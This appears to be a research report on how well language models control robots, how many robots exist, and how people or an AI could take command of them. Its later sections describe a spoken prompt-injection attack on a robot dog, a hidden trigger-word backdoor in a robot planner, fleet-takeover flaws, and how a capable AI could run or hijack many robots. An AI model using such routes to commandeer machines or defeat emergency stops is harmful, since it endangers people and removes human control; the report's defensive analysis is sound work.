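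| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

GPT-6 Astra did well when the hard part of a task was working out what to do, but badly when it was dexterity. It would have ranked lower on a benchmark with fewer puzzles. The model also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the robot policies did not.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the Chinese robot company Galbot, compares GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a well-known robot policy, on simulated household tasks. On single-step tasks from π0.5's training, π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 7. On multi-step tasks that were not in π0.5's training, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 25 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 14. The multi-step result is notable because transfer to new tasks is the main weakness of policies trained on demonstrations, and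 GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations to learn from.

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a group led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime then tested how high the model's scores could go. The model first studied each benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself a package of notes, reference motions and small programs. The team also allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps, so that it could notice a failed grasp and try again. Its success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9%. It exceeded 95% on several easier benchmarks, including variants of the kitchen tasks on which the best model had scored 5.5% in July.

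Zhang and colleagues had found that demonstrations lowered the success rate. Over 340 matched attempts, it fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the model saw an example with images, and to 12.9% when the example was in text only. The two groups used demonstrations differently, which partly reconciles their findings. Zhang's group gave the model one example from a different layout of the same task, and it may have copied positions that no longer applied. The SenseTime-led group let the model go through the whole training set and extract reusable code. This method helped less as the test tasks became less like the demonstrations, so part of the gain came from preparing on similar tasks.

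### No success in eleven plug insertions

The same SenseTime-led study had GPT-6 Astra control eight real robots without demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, about as reliably as in simulation. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on one mobile robot. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts, across three robots. A system with a true success rate of 20% would fail 11 times in a row about 9% of the time, so the model may sometimes be able to insert a plug, but it can't do so reliably.

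Robocurve found a similar divide in its real-robot tests. GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot trials early because the model kept commanding unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

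Controlling fingers was harder still. The Galbot Team tested whether controllers could continuously rotate an object in a simulated robot hand. GPT-6 Astra kept a cylinder within tolerance of the target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained only for that task. It usually held on to the object, but it couldn't let go with some fingers and move them while the others kept their grip.

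Tests on legged robots produced a similar result. The Galbot Team gave the model a route through an obstacle course and asked it to describe the humanoid's whole-body motion, half a second at a time, for a separate controller to follow. Each call required the model to produce 1,625 mutually consistent numbers. The robot never reached the goal in five attempts, but with a learned motion generator in place of the model, it got there in 13 seconds. When the SenseTime-led group had GPT-6 Astra steer a real humanoid through the manufacturer's walking controller, the robot turned, walked and stopped correctly in all three trials.

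Some of GPT-6 Astra's successes involved skills that robot policies tend to lack. In one task, it had to use a two-armed robot to put a flower into a vase, but the gripper's camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase. The model moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower. Policies trained on recorded human demonstrations have few examples of this to learn from, because the people recording them can see the scene directly and rarely need to move a camera.

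### Why simulated robots do better

Simulated and real results differ for several reasons, only some of which involve how well the simulator models physics.

The biggest is time, because most of these simulators stop while the model thinks. According to the SenseTime-led study, RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing per attempt. To test the effect of this delay, the group built a simulated apartment that kept running while the model thought. The model watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner shut off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. In another run, the model kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn while the sink overflowed.

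In simulation, a model can also retry without consequence. On a real arm, pressing too hard triggers a protective stop that usually ends the trial, and two of the three plug attempts on one robot ended in a collision fault. Motors also overheat. A finger reached 62°C after repeated grasps, and a hot torso motor ended both of a mobile robot's attempts to collect flowers. Giving the model ten times as many steps had roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo, but would not be realistic on hardware like this.

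A benchmark also comes with demonstrations, whereas a new job in a real building usually doesn't. People can make up for some of this missing preparation by hand. With one pair of real robot hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three grasps. It succeeded three times out of three after an engineer wrote basic grasping routines for it, so part of that success was the engineer's.

The models did simple pick-and-place nearly as well on real robots as in simulation, so inaccurate physics in the simulator can't fully explain their worse results on other tasks. Most of those tasks require a quick response to contact, or many attempts.

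### Minutes and dollars

These tests differ so much in task, help and price that their success rates mean little side by side. A few of the GPT-6 Astra results show the spread:

| Test | Task | How the model acted | Success | Time or tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toropov | Real robot puts a named object in the right container | Chose hand movements from camera images | 90% | About $5 |
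| SenseTime-led study | Long household tasks in simulation | Used notes and code made from demonstrations | Over 97% | Nearly an hour; about 1 million tokens |
| SenseTime-led study | Real humanoid picks up an object and drops it | Set arm-joint targets and opened or closed the hand | 2 of 3 | Over an hour |
| Galbot Team | Ten two-armed tasks in simulation | Chose hand positions | 26% | About 23 million tokens |
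| Galbot Team | The same ten tasks | Reviewed and corrected π0.5's movements | 48% | About 12 million tokens |

The SenseTime-led group uses a rule of thumb of about $1 per million tokens, because nearly all of the tokens were repeated input, which is cheap. What a user cares about is the cost of a finished task. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, that is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

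At the same token price, the Galbot Team's runs cost about $87 per success when GPT-6 Astra worked alone and $26 when it supervised the policy. (The price may not carry over exactly, so these are rough.)

The model's slowness is a bigger problem than its cost. In the Galbot Team's final attempt at the obstacle course, 30 seconds of motion required 250 calls to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each and took 2 hours 46 minutes in total.

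Engineers have found several ways to reduce the tokens and time these models need. When the SenseTime-led group had GPT-6 Astra review the policy's movements four at a time instead of one by one, it used 64% fewer tokens and succeeded slightly more often. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) tested the model on a cheap real robot that had to press a lift button. Giving the model files describing the robot's body cut the average time by 53%, and giving it experience from simulation cut it by 50%. The model also wrote a short program that used camera feedback to guide the hand. Such programs can run without waiting for the model, which makes them the most promising way to overcome its slowness in routine work.

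### Is this a trend?

The best evidence of progress comes from repeating the same test on successive models. XDOF, a company that builds robot infrastructure, has each model attempt 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times per task. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time in November. With 480 attempts per model, that difference is too large to be due to chance. The average wait for the model's next set of movements also fell, from 15 seconds to 10.1 seconds.

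The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. These improvements matter more than the average because the tasks involve soft objects and contact, and the robots had no sense of touch.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test, published in November after an October preview with real robot arms. The models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. They practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only their notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

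Thirty of those 61 successes came from three tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra performed perfectly: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack across 90 episodes. Companies like Figure show their humanoids doing such chores with policies trained for them. The test has no earlier edition, so it measures how well the models perform but not how fast they are improving.

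Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tries to put all such results on one scale. Its index works like a chess rating. If two policies have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the odds that the first outscores the second on the same benchmark are

$$10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra at 2,051 and π0, the best policy of October 2024, at about 1,250, which implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 that Astra would beat π0. Language models hold the first two places, ahead of every policy built for robots. The top-ranked system's odds of beating π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

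A policy can have high odds of winning and still rarely succeed. One that succeeds 10% of the time will beat one that succeeds 1% of the time in almost any long contest, but both fail too often to be useful. On the hardest tasks in a version of RoboDojo with real robots, the top language model finishes one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. That is more than the cost of a worker paid $20 an hour, unless the worker would need almost six hours for the task.

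Playground projects that if the recent pace lasts another year, the top model will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. The cost falls under the formula above because each attempt already costs only about $11.50, but nine in ten attempts now fail. At the slower two-year pace, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks. The faster projection depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, so the slower one seems safer, though XDOF's results suggest it is a bit pessimistic. A better measure of breadth is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

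The cause of the jump matters for Binder's argument. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding skill and robot control, as one would expect if the skills of remote work carry over to machines. In June, Ilie and colleagues wrote that Claude had got better at working with the robot dog without any concerted effort to improve it at robotics. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now score far higher on robot control than their coding or general ability would predict. Playground believes that the labs have begun training their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

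If so, the latest gains are weaker evidence that robot skill comes automatically with general intelligence. They would be stronger evidence for another part of Binder's case, that companies will train their models to run robots once it looks worthwhile, and that the models will learn quickly.

### Robot companies and their data

Robot companies reply that work involving difficult contact still needs data from robots. Generalist, which trains its models from scratch, has used the term "physical commonsense" for what is missing. Zhang and colleagues explain this as an implicit grasp of how objects touch, how much force they take and what will collide with what. The Galbot Team tested the point with simulated five-fingered hands. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra scored 16.6 alone, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. The policy supplied 88%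 of the movements in the combined runs. The team concluded that GPT-6 Astra still relied heavily on a capable policy for this kind of work.

Galbot has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the numbers support it, at least for the model it tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with tongs and T-shirts suggests the boundary is moving. If Playground is right about the extra training, the labs may also be accepting the companies' point by collecting robot data themselves.

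Researchers disagree about whether one large model could eventually control a robot by itself. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one could well handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything in robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small onboard model in case its internet connection failed.

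Who wins this argument matters less for AI's physical access than for the companies' sales. In the SenseTime-led study's comparison of control methods on RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 16%, while the best result, 54%, came from GPT-6 Astra with both its notes and π0.5. A language model that directs a good policy controls what the robot does, even if the policy moves the joints. As Berman and colleagues point out, testing a model alone will understate what it can do when connected to a competent controller, and every improvement in purpose-built policies gives it a better one.

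## Deployment records: how many robots exist and what they do

An AI could in principle use every robot that still works, but most published counts cover only one year's production or shipments. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had about 5 million in use. The number in use grew by 9%, or roughly 410,000, so about 190,000 old robots must have dropped out of the count that year.

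For newer types of robot, growth rates give a rough idea of the stock. If yearly production has grown by a factor $g$ every year and has now reached $P$, the total ever made is

$$S = P\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{P}{1 - 1/g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, an annual growth factor of $g = 4$. At that rate, the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 imply that about 21,000 had been made in total by the end of that year. Production of four-legged robots doubled every ten months ($g \approx 2.3$), and the total made by the end of 2025 was about 143,000.

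| Type | Production in 2025 | Rough stock in late 2026 | What most of them can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | Up to 70,000 | Walk or roll, gesture, sometimes grasp and carry |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 300,000 | Walk around with cameras and other sensors |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | Over 5 million | Repeat set motions in one spot |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | Over 100 million | Vacuum floors |
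| Drones | 16 million | Tens of millions | Fly, film and sometimes carry a small load |

The production figures come from Epoch AI. The stock of arms is IFR's count of industrial robots, most of which are arms. The other stock figures are rough estimates that assume production of four-legged robots stayed on trend in 2026, robot vacuums last five years, and drones last three years, although many military drones last for only one flight.

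The most common robots are the least capable. Robot vacuums have no arms, and neither do most drones or four-legged robots, which companies buy mainly for inspection, security and surveillance. Robot arms can do more, but only in the spot where engineers have bolted them down. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the new installations worldwide, compared with about 38,500 in the United States.

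What IFR calls professional service robots fall between vacuum cleaners and factory arms. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Most of the next largest group guide visitors, give information or let people attend remotely by video, and the third largest group cleans floors. KEENON (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, says it alone has more than 100,000 service robots in restaurants, hotels and other businesses. These machines move through spaces full of people every day, but few of them can pick anything up. Surgical robots, of which manufacturers sold 8,400 in 2025, do very fine work, but only at an operating table and under a surgeon's control. IFR bases its service-robot figures on 238 suppliers and doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably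 higher.

Amazon has one of the largest robot fleets of any owner. The company said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, and most of its robots carry shelves, carts or packages around warehouses. In December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported that a 62-billion-parameter robot model built by Amazon was running on 500 robots, which would be about one in 2,000 of the company's machines.

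### Counting humanoids

Market researchers disagree widely about the number of humanoids. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that IFR counted about 7,000 for 2025 and the research firm Omdia roughly 13,000. Counterpoint Research's count of 16,000 installations, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, agrees with Epoch AI's figure. The counts differ partly because IFR included only robots taller than 140 centimetres that were meant for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. That probably excludes the small models that sell best, such as Unitree's G1.

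The counts for the first half of 2026 are no closer together:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three of these figures. IDC's figure comes from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). All of them represent growth of several hundred percent in a year, so it is clearer that shipments are growing fast than how many robots were shipped.

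The newest figures come from Counterpoint, as reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids between July and September, bringing the year's total to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. Production would then have doubled about every seven months, slightly slower than Epoch AI's earlier trend.

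AgiBot's own production figure roughly matches market researchers' shipment estimates. Counterpoint's numbers imply that AgiBot, the Shanghai company that leads the market, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and about 4,600 in the third quarter, when its share fell to 28.8%. Adding the 5,168 that Omdia counted for 2025 gives about 19,500. AgiBot reported producing 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The match supports the estimates, though the market researchers may get some of their numbers from AgiBot.

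Company forecasts deserve less trust. In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. To reach even the lower figure, it would have to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter, more than Counterpoint counted for all manufacturers in the first six months.

AgiBot took in nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026, or about $31,000 per humanoid shipped. The average price was probably somewhat lower, because the company has other income, although revenue from the robots it rents out comes in later. Even $31,000 is below the $50,000 to $500,000 that VerWey gave for a humanoid in February, presumably because so many of the robots are small. Four-legged robots now start at about $1,600, after Chinese manufacturers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

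### What buyers do with them

Most humanoids are still used for performances, data collection or research. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of first-half shipments to these uses. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The last two shares total about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped. In April, the research firm IDC (2026) put performances, education, data collection and guided tours at more than 85% of deployments.

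TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" includes robots rented out for entertainment. AgiBot's small X2, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. Theme parks, shops and other public places also accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, so the newest shipments don't suggest that factories are quickly adopting these robots.

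None of these counts divides the robots' working hours into autonomous, scripted and teleoperated. IFR says only that most applications are specialised and "often require human teleoperation". Robots that dance in shows normally follow pre-programmed routines, and a person usually controls those that produce training data. These two uses and research together account for most shipments, so the typical new humanoid probably spends little of its day operating autonomously. The autonomous work is mostly among the other 37% or so, about 8,000 robots from the first half of 2026, and some of those surely have human help too.

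The companies with the most impressive software ship relatively few robots. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Figure's success in unfamiliar homes is therefore weak evidence of what the average humanoid can do today.

### Factory and warehouse pilots

AgiBot has published one of the more detailed accounts of factory work. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that eight of the company's robots worked around the clock for six days in June on a tablet production line in Nanchang. They loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within a millimetre, and told good products from bad ones without an error. The company doesn't say how often a person had to step in. Six days is also a short trial, given that Moravec's customers in the 1990s wanted six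 months without a serious problem.

The set-up time may matter more. The first workstation took about four months to set up, but each copy took one to two weeks. If that holds elsewhere, humanoids could spread quickly through factories with many identical stations and slowly through workplaces where every job is different. A more capable AI would help most by shortening the first set-up, which was presumably mostly spent adapting the robot to the job.

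The American logistics company GXO is moving more slowly. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement under which GXO would rent up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. GXO and Apptronik have worked together since 2024, but the trials to test whether the robots are safe and productive enough begin only in 2027. They will cover picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. If the robots meet the agreed targets, the first will start work in North America in late 2027. The full 1,000 would average 250 a year, about as many as manufacturers worldwide shipped every day and a half in the third quarter.

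Reliability figures from pilots may include human help. HumanoidMegaHub reports that a wheeled humanoid from the Swiss start-up Embodied AI reaches 98% reliability in factories, but also says that people teleoperate it from the first day, so the figure doesn't show how reliable the robot would be on its own. An AI that needed to move boxes would do better with more established, non-humanoid warehouse robots. The Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub in October with more than 90 of them, which are reportedly three to four times as productive as people.

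### Waymo

Driverless cars provide the fullest record of AI running a machine at scale. In mid-November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). If each car gave 25 rides a day, about 2,900 cars would be enough to provide half a million rides a week.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But for its cars to be no safer, Waymo would have to have overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold, which seems unlikely. Deaths are harder to compare. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so we would expect only about three deaths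 if people had driven this distance, and chance could easily double or halve that number.

Some strange failures don't show up in the average. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued driving on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

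A driverless car that is much safer than a person on average can still misread a situation that almost any driver would understand. Because the cars share their software, the same mistake can occur across the fleet, but Waymo can also withdraw the whole fleet from freeways at once. Both would be true of humanoids that run on one model. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and there are decades of crash statistics. But no humanoid maker appears to have published injuries or interventions per hour of work, and most of their robots haven't done enough autonomous work for such a figure to mean much.

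### How many could a capable AI use today?

Shipment counts leave out most of the information needed to judge how mature robots are and how much physical access they would give AI. They include every robot that leaves the factory, whether it works every day, sits in a rental company's storeroom or breaks in its first month. They also don't distinguish a full-size machine with working hands from a small one built to dance.

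If an AI as capable as a skilled teleoperator took control of every robot tomorrow, with every owner's permission, it could do varied physical work only through robots that can move themselves to the job and handle objects there.

| | Ever made | Still working | Mobile, with a usable hand or gripper | Usable robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 70,000 | 80% | 45% | About 25,000 |
| Four-legged robots | 300,000 | 80% | 2% | About 5,000 |

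The 70,000 adds up the 21,000 humanoids made by the end of 2025, another 38,000 shipped by September 2026, and 11,000 more if shipments have continued at the third quarter's pace. The 45% is roughly IFR's count of full-size professional humanoids in 2025 divided by Epoch AI's count of all humanoids. The 80% and the 2% are guesses. Wheeled bases with arms that no one counts as humanoids would add some more. The total of about 30,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but almost certainly not by a factor of ten, because there would be only 70,000 even if every humanoid ever made still worked and had good hands.

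Thirty thousand robots would also do less work than 30,000 people. If each robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day, it would do five hours of human work a day, and together they would replace about 19,000 full-time workers. Charging and repairs would reduce that number further.

Including fixed arms would greatly increase the number of machines. If one in ten of the 5 million industrial robots had a camera and a gripper that could hold more than one kind of part, an AI could use 500,000 arms for varied work, as long as people or other machines brought the work within reach. The one-in-ten share is another guess, and the arms would be of little use outside their factories.

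All of this concerns the useful work an AI could get done through robots. Far more machines are relevant to the harm it could do, because a car or an armed drone can do serious damage without hands.

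## Security tests, incidents and rules: who can take command of a robot

Counting usable robots as if every owner had given permission leaves out how an AI would get to send them commands. Isola argues that a software update could connect a robot to a cloud model, and that the same model might then control a car as easily as a factory arm. If so, an AI could gain command of robots much more easily. On-board models today need engineering that nobody does by accident, which is a modest safeguard.

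Isola argues that cloud models would spread ability quickly, because every robot with an internet connection would become a possible tool. He doesn't claim that they make any single robot better. He says robots run by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that unreliability matters most where safety is at stake.

An AI could get a connection to a robot in three ways: an owner grants it, a maker keeps it after the sale for updates and support, or an intruder takes it.

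### Owners who hand over control

Boston Dynamics has connected its four-legged robot Spot to Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's robot model. To have Spot pick up shoes, the model requests a camera image, finds the shoes in it and issues a "pickup" command. Spot's software controls the walking, navigation and grasping. The model can use only the commands Boston Dynamics has made available, which keeps the robot's behaviour predictable.

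Giving a model control of a robot can also give some control to anyone who can talk to the model. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers got an AI-run Unitree Go2 robot dog to attack a person just by talking to it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone gives a language model words that make it depart from its instructions. A single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work on other robots.

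Researchers at Binghamton University altered an AI model that plans a robot's tasks so that a hidden code word makes the robot act harmfully. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes the most alarming version. This attack is much harder to carry out than talking to a robot, because the attacker has to tamper with the model beforehand. But it is also harder to detect, and ordinary testing would probably miss it because the testers don't know the word. According to *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), the team also built a defence called PROTEA, which looks for unsafe plans before the robot carries them out.

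In both cases the model already had permission to run the robot, so a more secure connection would not have helped.

### Makers who keep a way in

Yarbo sells tracked yard robots that mow lawns and clear snow. In spring 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris found that the company had built in a way to reach them after the sale. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes an undocumented service that gave complete control of the robot's computer to anyone with the right password. Every robot had the same password. Owners could not switch the service off, and a factory reset did not remove it.

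Yarbo's customer support at first said this was a safe diagnostic feature. After Makris published his findings on 7 May, Yarbo (2026) confirmed the main ones, apologised, disabled the remote-support connections and reset the passwords. It later gave each robot its own credentials and limited users to machines they own or have permission to use. A co-founder told The Verge (2026) that future robots would install a temporary support connection only if the user asked for one. Yarbo is also securing its robots against intruders, which may make it harder for outsiders to check whether it keeps that promise.

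Yarbo sent out many of its fixes by remote update. A robot maker that gives up all remote access to its machines also loses the fastest way to fix them.

Humanoids have similar connections. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) adds that the servers were in China and that the program that manages updates also receives commands. A connection like this could give whoever controls the servers some control over the robots, even if the maker never uses it that way. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

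The maker's access to its robots could matter most once human-level AI exists. Writing and sending out robot updates is remote work, so an AI that can do all remote work could do it. If a robot company gave an AI that job, the AI would have the company's access to every connected robot without breaking into anything.

### Intruders

Researchers have been breaking into robots for years. In 2017 two of them assessed over a dozen robots and found nearly 50 flaws, as IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Recent cases involve far more machines, but the number a flaw might reach is usually much larger than the number anyone has taken over:

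| Made public | Robots | How many the flaw might reach | What the researchers did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Four Unitree models, two of them humanoids | Unknown | Published a demonstration that reboots a robot | Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most fixes |
| February 2026 | DJI Romo vacuums | Nearly 7,000 | Reported the flaw instead of exploiting it | DJI fixed the main flaw on 11 February |
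| May 2026 | Yarbo yard robots | Over 11,000 | Drove at least two, with a reporter watching | Yarbo disabled remote support and changed passwords |
| July 2026 | Shark vacuums | Up to 673,816 in one cloud region | Took control of a vacuum the researcher owned | SharkNinja fixed its servers |
| August 2026 | Unitree G1 EDU humanoids | Unknown | Tested the spread between two robots in one room | Unitree fixed its servers in July and released new firmware in September |

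In the DJI case, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and the servers then treated him as the owner of thousands of machines in 24 countries. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he could have watched through their cameras and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. *DJI Romo* (Brecher, 2026) reports that DJI had already fixed the main flaw when the story spread.

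Over 24 hours, a researcher saw the serial numbers of about 1.5 million Shark robot vacuums in one region of Amazon's cloud, and 44% of those vacuums replied to a test signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he didn't test or break into those machines. He had reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March, and the company took about 20 weeks to fix it.

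A hacked vacuum mainly threatens privacy, but a hacked yard robot can injure someone. For *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) lay down in front of a 200-pound Yarbo mower in California while the hacker, Makris, drove it from Germany. The blades were off, and Makris backed the machine away after its treads climbed onto Hollister's chest. Makris had also interrupted a robot mowing a field in New York state and steered it with an on-screen joystick. He was tracking over 11,000 Yarbo robots worldwide, though Fox News puts the number affected at roughly 6,000.

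Unitree's flaws are more relevant to physical work because they involve humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots nearby. The flaw affected several models because they share firmware, the software built into a device, as NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* explains. Unitree has reportedly shipped more than 37,000 robots, according to Activant Capital, but the infection could not simply jump to all of them. If each infected robot passes the infection to $R$ others on average, and $R$ is below 1, a single infection leads to an average total of

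$$N = 1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With $R = 0.5$ that is two robots, and with $R = 0.9$ it is ten. If $R$ is above 1, the infection can keep spreading until it runs out of vulnerable robots within range. A lone robot in a laboratory has an $R$ close to zero, while one in a rental company's storeroom might infect dozens. Rented robots also travel to shows, where they may come within range of others.

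Unitree seems to have become more responsive. In 2025 it stopped answering the researchers two months before they published. In 2026 it fixed a server fault before Olivier Laflamme made the G1 EDU flaws public, and the fix stopped the attack he had demonstrated, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the September firmware should also block the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked this himself.

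Other makers have left flaws unfixed. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Modern Robotics describes flaws in the robot's controller app that would let someone on the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and let an attacker on the local network stop the real operator from taking back control. Spain's cybersecurity agency had received no report of a fix.

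All of these intruders were people, and a person can steer only one or two robots at a time. This is largely why access to 11,000 yard robots didn't mean control of all of them at once. A capable AI could run a separate copy of itself for each robot. In Toropov's tests, which involved putting objects into containers, each attempt cost about $5. At that rate, having 11,000 robots each attempt one short task would cost $55,000. Hiring thousands of skilled operators for an illegal job would be far harder. However, today's models would fail at many tasks, and yard robots have no hands.

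### What would stop a capable AI with bad aims?

Most limits on robots protect against accidents or human intruders. They work differently against software that can plan around them.

**Network isolation** is the strongest limit on a cloud model, because a robot that can't reach the internet can't receive the model's commands. It also removes the benefits Isola describes, so owners who want those benefits will be reluctant to isolate their robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, advises Unitree owners to use isolated Wi-Fi and turn off Bluetooth. One Yarbo owner, a retired network architect, kept his mower on a separate guest network, which protected his other devices but still let the mower reach the internet. It was the mower Makris drove onto Hollister. Isolation also doesn't stop a harmful model that already runs on the robot.

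**Emergency stops** help only if software can't undo them. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), an attacker could re-arm the mower after someone had pressed its stop button. A switch that physically cuts power to the motors and can only be reset by hand would prevent this. But someone has to be close enough to press it, and each robot has to be stopped separately. Cutting power to a humanoid may also make it fall on the person who pressed the button, because it needs power to balance.

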